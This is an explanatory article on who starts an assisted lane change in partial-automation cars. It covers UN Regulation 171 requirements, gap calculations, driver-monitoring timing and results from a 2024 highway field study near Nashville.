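# Who starts the lane change: driver-requested, driver-confirmed and system-initiated lane changes in driver-assist systems

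## Four ways an assisted lane change can begin

Partial automation is driver assistance that steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver supervises throughout and remains responsible. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes it as Level 2 on a scale from 0, where the driver gets no sustained help, to 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. Many cars with partial automation can also steer themselves into the next lane. Some do so only when the driver asks, others propose a lane change and wait for approval, and a few begin one without a request or approval. The control mode of an assisted lane change is the way it begins.

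### Why the driver stays responsible

In the European Union, Japan and other places that apply UN vehicle rules, a manufacturer must get official certification, known as type approval, for a vehicle type before selling it. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the negotiation of these rules. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the conditions for partial automation, which it calls Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS).

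A driver-assist system responds to common situations within limits the manufacturer has declared. It is not designed to handle every road situation and may fail to recognise some. The driver must therefore watch both the traffic and the system, and handle whatever the system cannot. For this reason, UNECE leaves responsibility with the driver, even for a manoeuvre that the car began. Only at SAE Levels 3 to 5 may a system let the driver disengage from driving.

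The better the system works, the more drivers trust it and the less they watch, and in the extreme case they mistake it for a self-driving car. UNECE acknowledges this weakness in the regulation's introduction. Drivers can therefore be barely aware of a lane change for which they are fully responsible.

### The steps of a lane change

A lane change starts before the car moves sideways, with a reason such as a slow vehicle ahead, an upcoming exit or a lane that ends. A check of the mirrors and the gap in the next lane follows. The indicator then goes on, the car moves towards the lane marking, crosses it and settles in the new lane, and the indicator goes off.

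UNECE defines the lane change procedure as the period from switching the indicator on to switching it off. It defines the lane change manoeuvre as the part of that procedure from when the first front tyre crosses the marking until the rear wheels have fully crossed it. Durations for the two are not comparable, since a two-second manoeuvre can be part of a seven-second procedure.

Neither term covers the reason for the lane change or the check, and the control modes differ most in these two steps. Timing a lane change from when the indicator comes on therefore leaves out a good part of the subject.

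In a manual lane change the driver does every step. The assisted modes divide the steps as follows.

- **Driver-requested:** the driver finds the reason, checks the road and commands the lane change, usually with the indicator. The car makes its own check and does the steering. UN rules call this driver-initiated, and the command has to come without any prompt from the system.
- **Driver-confirmed:** the car finds the reason and displays a proposal. The driver checks the road and approves, and the car does the rest. If the driver does not respond, the car stays in its lane.
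- **System-initiated:** the car finds the reason, checks the gap, indicates and steers. The driver gets notice and can stop it. If the driver does not respond, the lane change goes ahead.

All of these exist in cars that people can buy. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of six cars with advanced partial automation on an interstate highway near Nashville in autumn 2024. Five could change lanes by themselves on that stretch when the driver requested it. One of the five would also suggest a lane change and carry it out after the driver confirmed, and another would begin one that the driver had neither requested nor confirmed. The team ran the tests in the United States because the UN rules do not bind cars sold there.

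### One slow lorry, four times

Suppose a car is doing 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway, 250 metres behind a lorry doing 80 km/h. The gap shrinks by about 11 metres a second. A faster car is approaching from behind in the left lane, still some way off. Time zero is the moment the indicator comes on.

The three seconds between the indicator coming on and the car reaching the lane marking are UNECE's normal minimum. The other times are invented and are the same in every column, so that the columns differ only in who does each step.

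| Time, and distance to the lorry | Manual | Driver-requested | Driver-confirmed | System-initiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 s, 250 m | Driver decides to pass | Driver decides to pass | Car proposes to pass | Car decides to pass |
| −8 s to 0 | Driver checks mirrors and gap | Driver checks mirrors and gap | Driver checks mirrors and gap, then approves; car checks gap | Car checks gap; driver supervises, perhaps with no lane change in mind |
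| 0, 161 m | Driver switches the indicator on | Driver switches the indicator on, which is the command; car checks gap | Car switches the indicator on | Car switches the indicator on and notifies the driver |
| 0 to +3 s | Driver steers towards the marking | Car steers, driver watches | Car steers, driver watches | Car steers; driver takes in what is happening and can stop it |
| +3 s to +5 s, 128 m to 106 m | Driver steers across | Car steers across | Car steers across | Car steers across |
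| +7 s, 83 m | Driver settles in the new lane, indicator off | Car settles, indicator off | Car settles, indicator off | Car settles, indicator off |

The three assisted columns are identical from the moment the tyre reaches the marking. Before that, they differ most in how long the driver has known about the lane change. When the car starts to cross, a driver who wanted to pass has had the lane change in mind for eleven seconds, and a driver who approved a proposal has known for somewhat less time. In the last column, the driver may first learn of it when the indicator comes on, three seconds before the crossing. In those three seconds, the driver has to notice the signal, understand which way the car is going, look in the mirror, judge the speed of the car coming up behind, and act if something is wrong.

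UNECE treats three seconds' notice as a minimum to provide where possible, and a manufacturer could announce the lane change much earlier. With long enough notice, the driver-confirmed and system-initiated modes would look much alike to an attentive driver. An inattentive driver would still stay behind the lorry in the confirmed mode and pass it in the system-initiated mode.

### Deciding, judging the gap, stopping

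Saying that the driver is "in control" of a lane change can mean that the driver decides to make it, judges whether the gap is big enough, or can stop it. A driver can have one of these kinds of control without the others, and the control mode determines only who decides. In manual and requested lane changes, the driver decides. In a confirmed one, the car picks the moment and the driver approves or rejects the change, while in a system-initiated one the car decides.

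In a manual lane change, the driver alone judges the gap. In every assisted mode, the car checks it too, and the driver is still supposed to look. The car needs sensors that cover the front, side and rear, and under UN rules its software compares the gap to a vehicle approaching from behind with a minimum called the critical distance. Two checks are better than one if both are done properly. But a driver may skip the mirror because the car will check, and an engineer who assumes the driver has looked may make the car's check lenient. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but if both are made, nobody has properly judged the gap.

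The driver can stop a lane change in all four modes. UNECE requires that a steering input of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram bag, override the car's steering. The system can also block a lane change or cancel one before the car crosses the marking. This is called a suppression, and the system must notify the driver when it happens.

Drivers sometimes use the override when there is no apparent danger. Several times in one of the Nashville cars, drivers took back the wheel partway through a lane change they had requested. Mattas and colleagues found no safety reason in the video and suggested that the drivers were impatient. A driver's intervention alone is therefore not evidence that the car did something unsafe.

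The driver nominally has the same power to stop the manoeuvre in every column of the table, but that power is useful only if the driver knows about the manoeuvre in time. When the driver finds out depends on who decided to change lanes.

### Consent and veto

Engineers argued about whether a person or a computer should initiate an action long before cars could change lanes on their own. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms with a computer's help. Their ten-level scale, from full human control to full computer autonomy, became the standard way to describe how people and computers share control.

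Two neighbouring levels of automation matter most for lane changes. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reproduces the wording for both. At the lower level, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", which describes a driver-confirmed lane change. At the next level up, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", which describes a system-initiated lane change with notice.

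Terms from aviation fit even better. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA report on airliner cockpits, describes management by delegation, in which the autopilot carries out the pilot's instruction, such as a new heading or altitude. A driver-requested lane change works the same way. Under management by consent, the automation pursues goals on its own but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Under management by exception, it does everything the mission requires unless the pilot objects.

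Billings's example of consent is the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. Billings knew of no earlier aircraft that worked this way. The attraction was that a pilot who must agree to each phase stays involved, knows what the system will do next, and can intervene if the timing is wrong.

Billings added that this consent has to be informed. In 1991, basic research was still needed on how to keep it from becoming "perfunctory". Giving the operator more to do is the obvious remedy, but Billings warned that pilots resent tasks whose only purpose is to prove that they are still there, and that they find ways around them. A task meant to keep pilots involved therefore has to matter to the flight, and the pilots have to see that it does. A confirmation prompt for a lane change that any driver would approve may fail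 that test.

In a driver-confirmed lane change, the driver approves that specific lane change in the current traffic. A looser definition of consent would be too weak to be useful here. Billings noted that, taken to its logical conclusion, consent covers even an automatic stabilising function if the pilot can switch it off. By the same reasoning, a driver who once enabled system-initiated lane changes in a settings menu would have consented to all of them.

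Human-factors researchers disagree about how much confirmation achieves. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and aware of the situation, which favours confirmation. But *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley) classes accepting or rejecting a computer's actions with monitoring it, as "out-of-the-loop" work in which a person oversees a process without running it. On that view, a driver who confirms a lane change is closer to one who only monitors the system than to one who requests the change.

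Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, go further and question whether models built on such levels predict human performance at all. Shneiderman objects to using a single scale because the amount of automation and the amount of human control are separate dimensions, and a designer can aim for a lot of both. Assisted lane changes give that objection some support, since the car does the same steering in all three assisted modes while the driver's control over the decision varies a great deal. The scale is useful for naming the modes, but only measurement can show whether a mode higher up the scale leaves drivers less aware or makes lane changes less safe.

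### How each mode might fail

Each assisted mode has a failure that seems natural to it. These are hypotheses, and each has a plausible argument against it.

In a driver-requested lane change, the driver might make the request without looking. A driver who wants to pass might signal on the assumption that the car will refuse if the lane is occupied. If so, drivers would probably request changes into gaps they would not take when driving manually, and safety would depend on whether the car blocks those requests. However, a driver who has just thought of changing lanes has good reason to check the mirror, and years of manual driving have made this a habit.

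Drivers who are asked to confirm each lane change may come to approve out of habit, the perfunctory consent that Billings feared. After fifty sensible proposals, a driver might approve the next one without checking. The signs would be quick approvals with no mirror glance, and poor proposals accepted about as readily as good ones. But the prompt might work as intended and get the driver to look when they otherwise wouldn't have.

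A driver may notice a system-initiated lane change too late. Mattas and colleagues say the developer has to allow time for the driver to realise that a lane change is happening. If drivers notice late, their first glance or first touch of the wheel would come after the tyre has crossed the marking. On the other hand, a driver with no lane changes to plan may have more attention left for supervising, though this assumes that the spare attention goes to the road.

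Driver monitoring, which uses sensors to check whether the driver is paying attention, could detect some of this. UNECE requires it to track whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking, with head position as a supplement. Above 10 km/h, the system must prompt the driver to put their hands back on the wheel (a hands-on request) after at most five seconds with the hands off. It can wait up to five seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. It must also prompt the driver to look back at the road after at most five seconds of looking away.

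Those limits are long compared with the time a lane change takes. The car may not begin one while it detects that the driver is disengaged, but a driver who looks away just after the indicator comes on could miss all three seconds before the crossing and the first two seconds of the crossing before any prompt is due. Looking at the instrument panel does not count as looking at the road, so a driver who reads a proposal there is looking away under the gaze rule.

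An approval given out of habit is even harder to detect, because the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, and every reading is normal. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on driving.

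## What the UN rules ask of each mode

UN rule-makers first allowed driver-requested lane changes, the mode in which the driver knows about the lane change earliest. They later allowed driver-confirmed lane changes, which the car proposes, and then system-initiated ones, which the car begins on its own. At each step, the driver does less before the car crosses into the next lane, and the rules require more of the car.

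### The indicator as a command

UN Regulation No 79, which covers steering equipment, classes a lane change commanded by the driver as a Category C automatic steering function. Law Insider, an online database of legal clauses, reproduces the wording in *Common use of Lane Change Procedure Clause in Contracts*. Category C works only when Category B1, the function that keeps the car in its lane, is already active. The lane change procedure starts as soon as the driver switches on the indicator by hand, but the car may not move sideways for the first second.

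A car or van must finish crossing the lane marking less than five seconds after a front tyre reaches it. Heavier vehicles have ten seconds, according to the same clause at Law Insider. The indicator stays on throughout the crossing, and the system must switch it off within half a second of resuming normal lane keeping. If the system detects a critical situation before the crossing starts, it must suppress the lane change procedure.

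Category C does not allow a car to decide for itself when to change lanes. The nearest it came was a 2020 amendment that provided for a "two-step" interface, in which the driver gives the command in two separate actions. The amendment is listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments*, part of an online library of vehicle regulations.

### From fixed times to declared behaviour

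Regulation No 171 entered into force on 22 September 2024 for every country bound by it, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2024). It covers partial automation that goes beyond what Regulation 79 permits. A lane-change function approved under Regulation 79 can remain under that rule unless the manufacturer declares it part of a system covered by Regulation 171. ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, reported in *New UN regulation paves the way for the roll out of additional driver assistance systems* that the new rule no longer restricts lane-change systems to motorways.

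Regulation 79 sets specific requirements for each function. Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer declares what its system can do and where, and the approval authority checks the declaration through an audit, physical tests and reports from cars in use. Regulation 171 therefore omits some of the time limits in Regulation 79. Its original text has no five-second limit on the crossing, for example. The car must complete the crossing "without undue delay" and should aim to make it in one continuous movement.

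The indicator may run for less than the usual three seconds before the crossing only if national traffic rules permit it and other road users still get enough warning. The car may start crossing more than seven seconds after the procedure begins only if national rules allow it. While crossing, the car should add no more than 1.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration to what the bend already requires.

How strict a requirement is depends on its wording. If the regulation says the system "shall" do something, the system must do it every time, including in every relevant test. UNECE uses "shall aim to" where the result may sometimes be impossible or inappropriate, and "shall be designed to" where an authority can check compliance better by examining the design than by watching the car. A manufacturer that misses a requirement of either of these last two kinds can still get approval, but must explain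 why it missed and show that the system is still free of unreasonable risk. UNECE defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable situations.

### What the car owes in each mode

Paragraph 5.3.7.2 sets a condition for starting a lane change in each mode. The driver must have given a command in the driver-requested mode, acknowledged the car's intention in the driver-confirmed mode, or had "sufficient notice to react" in the system-initiated mode. In every mode, the car must not start the lane change if it detects that the driver is disengaged.

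The original text went no further on the system-initiated mode, and UNECE printed the word "Reserved" in place of the detailed conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later supplement removed the original version's references to the mode to avoid misinterpretation. The 01 series of amendments added the conditions. Its purpose, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), is to regulate system-initiated manoeuvres and systems that may skip hands-on requests. The series became binding on 26 September 2025, following a notice from the United Nations (2025). The last column of the table is based on this series, and the other two on the original text.

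| | Driver-requested | Driver-confirmed | System-initiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Explicit command, unprompted by the car | Driver approves a displayed proposal | Driver gets notice and time to reject |
| Reason for the manoeuvre | Left to the driver | Must be justifiable, and must still exist at the start | Must be justifiable, and must still exist at the start |
| Traffic rules | No assurance of compliance | Aims not to propose a breach of signs; may not propose crossing a forbidden line | Aims not to breach signs or right of way; may not cross a forbidden line |
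| Traffic behind | Critical distance | Critical distance, plus the aim of causing no braking | Critical distance, plus the aim of causing no unreasonable braking |
| Where | Roads the manufacturer declares | Roads the manufacturer declares | Motorways and their slip roads, with hands-on requests in operation |

In the requested mode, the car carries out the lane change competently but does not assess whether it is a good idea. If the driver requests overtaking where a sign forbids it, UNECE gives no assurance that the car will not overtake, though the manufacturer can declare that its system complies with a given rule.

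A system that proposes lane changes must have a reason for each one and needs the driver's approval before it starts. After the driver approves, the system must check that the path is clear, that the reason still exists, and that the target lane lets the car settle into stable control and lies within the system's declared limits. The lane change should also be expected to finish before the car comes to a standstill, unless stopping is necessary for navigation or to give way. If the system proposed the change because of a slow lorry ahead, and the lorry speeds up before the change starts, the driver's approval no longer counts.

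However, UNECE lets the car propose a connected series of manoeuvres for a single approval, as long as the driver can understand the combination. A driver might approve two lane changes towards an exit with one press of a button. By the time the second begins, the car may be moving into a gap that did not exist when the driver looked. The second change then relies on the car's own repeated check, although the driver was supposed to share the checking.

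The rules for system-initiated lane changes include most of the conditions for driver-confirmed ones and add others. The driver must be able to reject the manoeuvre easily and in time. After a rejection, the car may not start the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. Without this rule, a driver who wants to stay behind a lorry might have to keep rejecting the same overtaking manoeuvre.

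The 01 series also requires these cars to anticipate traffic and avoid a collision when the vehicle in front brakes or swerves out to reveal an obstacle, and when another vehicle cuts in. While the car is stopped, the system must ask the driver to acknowledge having read and understood the information about the system. It must repeat the request at least monthly, or every three months if the car can tell its users apart, but a driver whom the car recognises as having already given the acknowledgement need not give it again.

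If the driver stops responding to warnings on a motorway, even the original text required a car with either of the two more automated modes to be able to change lanes, where possible and safe, towards a slower lane or the emergency lane before it stops. That text did not require this of cars that change lanes only on request.

The system's duties grow as the driver's part shrinks, but the added duties are mostly to judge when a lane change makes sense and whether it is legal, and several are only aims. UNECE concedes in the introduction that proposed and system-initiated manoeuvres may not be able to comply fully with traffic rules, because the rules differ so much between countries. It relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. That is reasonable for a proposed manoeuvre, where the driver has to do something before the car changes lanes, but less so for a system-initiated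 one, because the driver may not have been thinking about changing lanes at all.

### How large a gap

In the original text, UNECE sets the same minimum gap to a vehicle coming up from behind for all three modes. The car must be designed so that the approaching vehicle never has to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least as far behind as the car changing lanes travels in one second. This assumes that the approaching vehicle starts braking a set time after the crossing begins.

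The formula follows from what the vehicle behind does. At first its driver has not reacted, so the gap shrinks at the full difference in speed. Then the driver brakes at 3 m/s² until the two speeds match, and the gap shrinks by a further amount that depends on the square of the speed difference. What remains must be at least the one-second margin. Adding the three parts gives the critical distance:

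critical distance = (speed difference × reaction time) + (speed difference² ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²)) + (own speed × 1 s)

If a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) moves in front of one travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the speed difference is 8.3 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, the gap shrinks by 3.3 metres before braking starts and by 11.6 metres during braking. Adding the margin of 27.8 metres gives a critical distance of about 43 metres. With a reaction time of 1.4 seconds, the gap shrinks by 11.7 metres before braking starts, and the critical distance rises to about 51 metres.

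The shorter time applies if the car's sensors have detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least one second while the car was drifting towards the marking. Otherwise the longer time applies. UNECE does not explain the two values in the regulation, but they differ by exactly that one second. A plausible reading is that the driver behind always gets 1.4 seconds to react. If the view between the two vehicles was clear during the drift, one second of that time has already passed when the tyre reaches the marking.

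This makes the sideways drift a second signal, alongside the indicator. A car that stays in the middle of its lane with the indicator on and then moves across quickly gives less of this signal, so it needs the larger gap.

| Own speed | Speed of vehicle behind | Critical distance, 0.4 s | Critical distance, 1.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 100 km/h | 28 m | 28 m |
| 100 km/h | 130 km/h | 43 m | 51 m |
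| 80 km/h | 130 km/h | 60 m | 74 m |
| 100 km/h | 160 km/h | 81 m | 97 m |

The third row shows the familiar case of a car that has slowed to a lorry's speed before pulling out. Its one-second margin is smaller than that of a car that moves over early, but it needs a much larger gap because the squared term dominates. A system that decides early can therefore use gaps that are too small for one that decides late.

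These distances are short. At 43 metres, the vehicle behind is only 1.2 seconds away at its own speed, and its driver has to brake firmly for almost three seconds. UNECE defines a risk of imminent collision as one that takes braking of 5 m/s² or more to avoid, and the permitted 3 m/s² is more than half of that. A lane change that meets the requirement can still annoy or frighten the driver behind.

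Driver-confirmed lane changes also aim to avoid making the vehicle behind brake at all, unless traffic makes it necessary. UNECE sets no distance for this aim, and the gap needed depends on how quickly the car can accelerate. Suppose the car speeds up from 100 to 130 km/h at a steady 1 m/s² as it changes lanes, while the vehicle behind stays at 130 km/h. The gap shrinks by 35 metres before the speeds match. Leaving a one-second gap at 130 km/h takes another 36 metres, so the starting gap has to be about 71 metres, compared with the 43 metres the basic rule accepted.

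Slowing down has the opposite effect. If the car will brake during the lane change, it must include that braking in its calculation, and it may not brake harder than 2 m/s² except to avoid or soften an imminent collision. If the vehicle behind ends up too close, the car may not increase its braking for at least two seconds after the lane change, except in danger or as a normal response to the road and other traffic.

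### When the lane looks empty

If the car detects no vehicle behind it, it must still do the calculation, assuming there is one just at the edge of its rear sensors' range, travelling at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. The short reaction time applies. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car whose sensors reach back 60 metres can therefore change lanes only at about 80 km/h or faster. Below that speed, a vehicle it cannot detect might be too close, even if the lane looks empty.

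For driver-confirmed lane changes, the imaginary vehicle travels at the speed limit plus ten per cent, again capped at 130 km/h. On a road with a 100 km/h limit, a car travelling at 80 km/h must therefore detect vehicles about 37 metres behind it, instead of 30. The extra ten per cent makes no difference on a road with a 130 km/h limit, because the speed is already at the cap.

The cap is the weakness of this rule on German motorways without a speed limit. A car doing 120 km/h might have sensors that reach back 80 metres while another car approaches at 200 km/h from just beyond that range. The system's calculation uses a follower speed of 130 km/h, which requires a gap of only 36 metres, so the car starts to cross. At the follower's actual speed, the required gap is about 125 metres. To keep the one-second margin, the driver behind would have to brake at about 6.5 m/s², more than twice the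 permitted figure. Longer-range sensors solve the problem, as does a driver who looks in the mirror, provided the driver knows a lane change is coming.

The same gap calculation can be too strict in slow traffic. When two lanes merge at 50 km/h, there are rarely even 14 metres in front of each car. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), UNECE's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) adopted draft changes in May 2026 that would let a system deviate from the calculation at up to 60 km/h if the manufacturer explains how.

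### Missing the notice while counting as attentive

UNECE requires the system to notify the driver three seconds before a system-initiated manoeuvre. This is separate from the requirement to indicate to other road users for three seconds, though one dashboard signal shown when the indicator comes on could satisfy both. The notice must be visual, but it doesn't need a sound or steering-wheel vibration. The warning for a distracted driver does need a second type of signal, such as sound or vibration, unless the system can ensure that the driver has seen the warning.

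A driver who is looking elsewhere will miss a silent notice, and all three seconds of it can pass before the prompt to look back at the road (the eyes-on request) is due at five seconds. So it seems that such a driver could still count as attentive when the car starts to cross into the next lane.

Read strictly, the original text rules this out. A driver counts as visually disengaged as soon as their gaze leaves every area relevant to the driving task, and the five seconds are only the deadline for the warning. So if the driver is still looking at a phone when the crossing is due, the system should not begin it, even though no warning has sounded yet.

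The strict reading has two weaknesses. First, UNECE generally defines disengagement as the system finding that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. A manufacturer might argue that a glance of two or three seconds does not meet this definition. Second, to count as engaged again, a driver has to look at a relevant area for a "sufficient duration", which depends on the situation but must be at least 200 milliseconds. A driver could look away as the notice appears, look up 0.3 seconds before the crossing, and qualify. That is enough time to see the road but hardly enough to work out that the car is about to leave its lane, check a mirror and object.

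UNECE tells manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away from the road, for instance by requiring the driver to look back at the road for longer, but lets them decide how much longer.

The timing of the car's attention check also matters. If a manoeuvre counts as "initiated" when the indicator comes on, a driver could be attentive at that instant and then look away for the whole three seconds that follow. A check at the start of the crossing would be more useful. The original wording does not specify which moment counts for lane changes, and it has no rule for a driver who disengages halfway across.

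The 01 series helps, but its most specific numerical rule does not cover a driver who looks away briefly. A car may not begin a system-initiated manoeuvre if it has shown the driver an eyes-on request in the previous seven seconds. This rule applies to a driver who has just stared at a phone for five seconds, but looking away for three seconds is too short to trigger a request.

Other conditions in the package could catch that driver. Manufacturers must add further strategies to make sure the driver is engaged beforehand, and must explain what the car does if the driver disengages partway through, which might mean finishing the manoeuvre or stopping. Under amended wording from 2025, the car also checks that the driver has looked where the manoeuvre requires within an appropriate period before it starts. For a move to the left, that presumably means the left mirror or the lane to the left.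 This is the most promising fix because it checks for the relevant glance, not just that the driver is looking somewhere ahead. How strict the check is depends on what period an authority accepts as appropriate.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft changes of May 2026 would add a time limit to the general rule, barring a manoeuvre once the driver counts as disengaged for more than two seconds. A driver who looked down at the start of a three-second notice and kept looking down would pass that limit a second before the crossing, and the car would have to wait. This is a clear improvement on a five-second reading, but it is more lenient than the strict reading of the original text, since a driver could look away for the last two seconds and still qualify. The draft keeps 200 milliseconds as the minimum length of a look back. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records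 that GRVA sent the draft to a vote in November 2026.

The 01 series confines system-initiated manoeuvres to motorways and bars them while the car is withholding hands-on requests, so the driver's hands should be on or near the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs describes the next package, the 02 series, as extending these manoeuvres to other roads and to hands-off driving, with stronger monitoring of the driver. A driver with free hands has to grasp the wheel before steering against the car, which uses up part of the notice time. The same summary includes neither a longer notice time nor a new limit in seconds on looking away. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a further proposal would revise the paragraph that contains the seven-second block to clarify how to determine the driver's engagement.

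As the rules are written, a driver can miss most of a three-second notice and still count as engaged, but can miss all of it only if the rules are read leniently or the check is badly timed. Manufacturers can prevent this within the existing rules by giving longer notice, adding a sound and waiting for a mirror glance.

### Approval tests

Annex 4 of the original regulation describes the physical tests. In the basic test of a driver-requested lane change, the car drives straight behind a vehicle travelling at least 20 km/h slower than the car's set speed. The driver starts the procedure, and the car must move 3.5 metres sideways into the next lane. The authority runs the test at least twice and repeats it once if one run fails. The system passes with two successful runs and the manufacturer's own evidence that it behaves as declared in at least 90 per cent of the corresponding tests.

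Extended tests then vary the conditions. At a minimum, the authority tries:

- overtaking or oncoming traffic in the target lane
- different kinds of road user approaching from behind
- a vehicle alongside that prevents the lane change
- another vehicle moving into the same space at the same time.

The last two test whether the system refuses a lane change, which matters most if drivers request lane changes without looking. UNECE does not prescribe exact speeds and distances for these tests. The authority chooses them based on what the manufacturer has declared, and judges the result against the general requirements. Two cars approved by different authorities may therefore have been tested in rather different traffic. The authority must also assess the system in real traffic in at least one country where it will operate.

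Driver-confirmed lane changes have no physical test of their own. UNECE refers authorities to the test for driver-requested lane changes, which begins after the driver has started the procedure. The original annex included a separate test for system-initiated lane changes, although the conditions they would have to meet were still blank. That test is nearly identical to the one for driver-requested lane changes, except that the car starts the procedure.

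This makes sense if the purpose is to test the steering and the sensors, which do the same job in every mode. UNECE requires that the driver's settings and inputs not affect the outcome, and that nobody correct the steering. The tests therefore don't measure whether an ordinary driver reads a proposal before approving it, or notices a system-initiated lane change in time to stop it, which is where the modes differ.

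### Audit and reports from the road

The approval process covers the driver's role mainly through the audit. The manufacturer must explain the timing of the system's proposals and notices, show evidence that the driver monitoring works, analyse foreseeable misuse, and show how the design respects the minimum gap. The authority checks several situations that are critical for the displays, the warnings and the driver's ability to take over.

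An audit can examine what a track test cannot, such as the reasoning behind a four-second notice. But its quality depends on the manufacturer's studies and on how hard the authority questions them. UNECE sets no minimum share of drivers who must notice a lane change before the car reaches the marking, or who must reject a bad proposal.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor how the system performs in use. If it learns of a crash that left someone needing medical help or set off an airbag, it must notify the authority as soon as practical. This applies if the system was on during the crash or in the five seconds before it. The manufacturer then investigates whether the system contributed. This duty does not cover a lane change that makes the driver behind brake hard but causes no collision.

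The manufacturer must also report at least once a year. The original text requires the report to include at least the number of serious crashes, the distance driven with the system active, how often the system responded to an unavailable driver, and how often it switched itself off and why. It does not require the number of lane changes, suppressions or driver interventions, or a breakdown of any figure by control mode. From these figures alone, an authority could not tell whether confirmed lane changes lead to fewer crashes than requested ones.

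According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the 2026 proposal on driver engagement would also revise the paragraph on annual reports and introduce tracking of system-initiated manoeuvres. Comparing the three modes would also require the same count for driver-requested and driver-confirmed lane changes on similar roads.

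## The I-24 experiment: timing and gaps in live traffic

UN approval tests check whether an assisted lane change meets the rules, but they do not compare control modes. Mattas and colleagues, mostly from Vanderbilt University or the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, made a rare comparison on a public road. They drove six cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville for a week in autumn 2024 and analysed 692 lane changes. At the time, UN rule-makers were drafting the requirements for system-initiated lane changes and had almost no data on such lane changes.

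The team timed manual, driver-requested, driver-confirmed and system-initiated lane changes, but had enough data on gaps to the car behind only for the manual and driver-requested ones.

### Six cars, one week

The study calls the cars A to F. Car F's lane-change feature did not work on this stretch of road, so it provided data only on manual lane changes. Cars A to E, each from a different manufacturer, all made requested lane changes. Car D also offered confirmed lane changes and car E system-initiated ones, so the study's data on each of these two types comes from a single model of car.

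Each car carried a safety driver and at least one passenger, who took notes and kept in touch with the other cars. A satellite receiver with motion sensors recorded each car's path. Cameras filmed the road ahead, the road behind and the instrument cluster. The researchers used the notes and video to sort the lane changes by mode. They report no measurements of where the drivers looked.

Many of the lane changes were incidental, made to get into formation for other tests, catch up with the group or overtake. The team identified all the lane changes from the position data and discarded any that moved the car less than three metres sideways. It also required the sideways speed to start and end at zero, which removed double lane changes and many manual ones in which the driver edged across in steps. This check could also have removed an assisted lane change in which the car paused halfway and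 then resumed, so the timing results describe uninterrupted lane changes.

### Car D's five seconds

Car D completed its lane changes in around 5 seconds, while the other systems took 7 seconds or more. Car D was also the only one that offered confirmed lane changes, but this alone doesn't show that confirmation makes them faster. Confirmation could save time because a driver who has already approved the lane change needs no further warning, so the car could move at once.

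The study does not support linking Car D's brisk sideways movement to the driver's confirmation. The car also made requested lane changes, and when Mattas and colleagues pooled its assisted modes, the movement was nearly the same every time. If the car had moved briskly only after a confirmation, the pooled data would have shown two patterns. The manufacturer seems to have chosen this speed for every assisted lane change. Mattas and colleagues suggest that the developer wanted the car to finish quickly once it detected a safe gap, before the traffic could change.

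Car D moved sideways faster than most of the safety drivers did when they changed lanes themselves. The drivers rotated between cars, and neither they nor the passengers called car D's lane changes uncomfortable or unsafe. The other four systems had lower peak sideways speeds and accelerations than the human drivers.

Manual lane changes reached a higher peak speed than requested ones but took longer on average, so the drivers must have moved less evenly, perhaps drifting slowly at first and then crossing quickly. Requested lane changes that the driver took over partway through also lasted longer, possibly because of the handover.

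### The shape of the movement

The assisted lane changes were so regular that Mattas and colleagues could describe each car's with a single curve. It shows sideways speed over time: the speed rises smoothly from zero to a peak and falls smoothly back to zero. Each side of the peak is half a cosine wave:

sideways speed = (peak speed ÷ 2) × [1 + cos(π × time from peak ÷ width)]

Each side of the curve has its own width, which is the number of seconds that side lasts. The widths are separate because the cars took longer to settle into the new lane than to start moving. An ordinary cosine or bell curve has two identical sides, so it would not show this difference.

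Lane width provides a check on the fitted numbers. The average sideways speed over each half-wave is half the peak speed, so the distance the car moves sideways is half the peak speed multiplied by the total width. This should be about one lane, which is normally 3.66 metres wide on American interstates.

| Car | Peak sideways speed | Speeding up | Slowing down | Total | Implied sideways distance |
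|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 m/s | 3.6 s | 4.7 s | 8.4 s | 3.7 m |
| B | 0.77 m/s | 4.2 s | 5.9 s | 10.0 s | 3.8 m |
| C | 0.91 m/s | 3.4 s | 4.6 s | 8.0 s | 3.6 m |
| D | 1.34 m/s | 2.6 s | 3.0 s | 5.6 s | 3.7 m |
| E | 0.87 m/s | 3.5 s | 5.4 s | 8.9 s | 3.9 m |

All five cars cover a distance close to one lane. Car D reaches a higher peak speed and takes less time both before and after the peak, with the two times nearly equal. The other four start quickly and finish slowly, which Mattas and colleagues interpret as slight urgency to claim the space, followed by care in centring the car.

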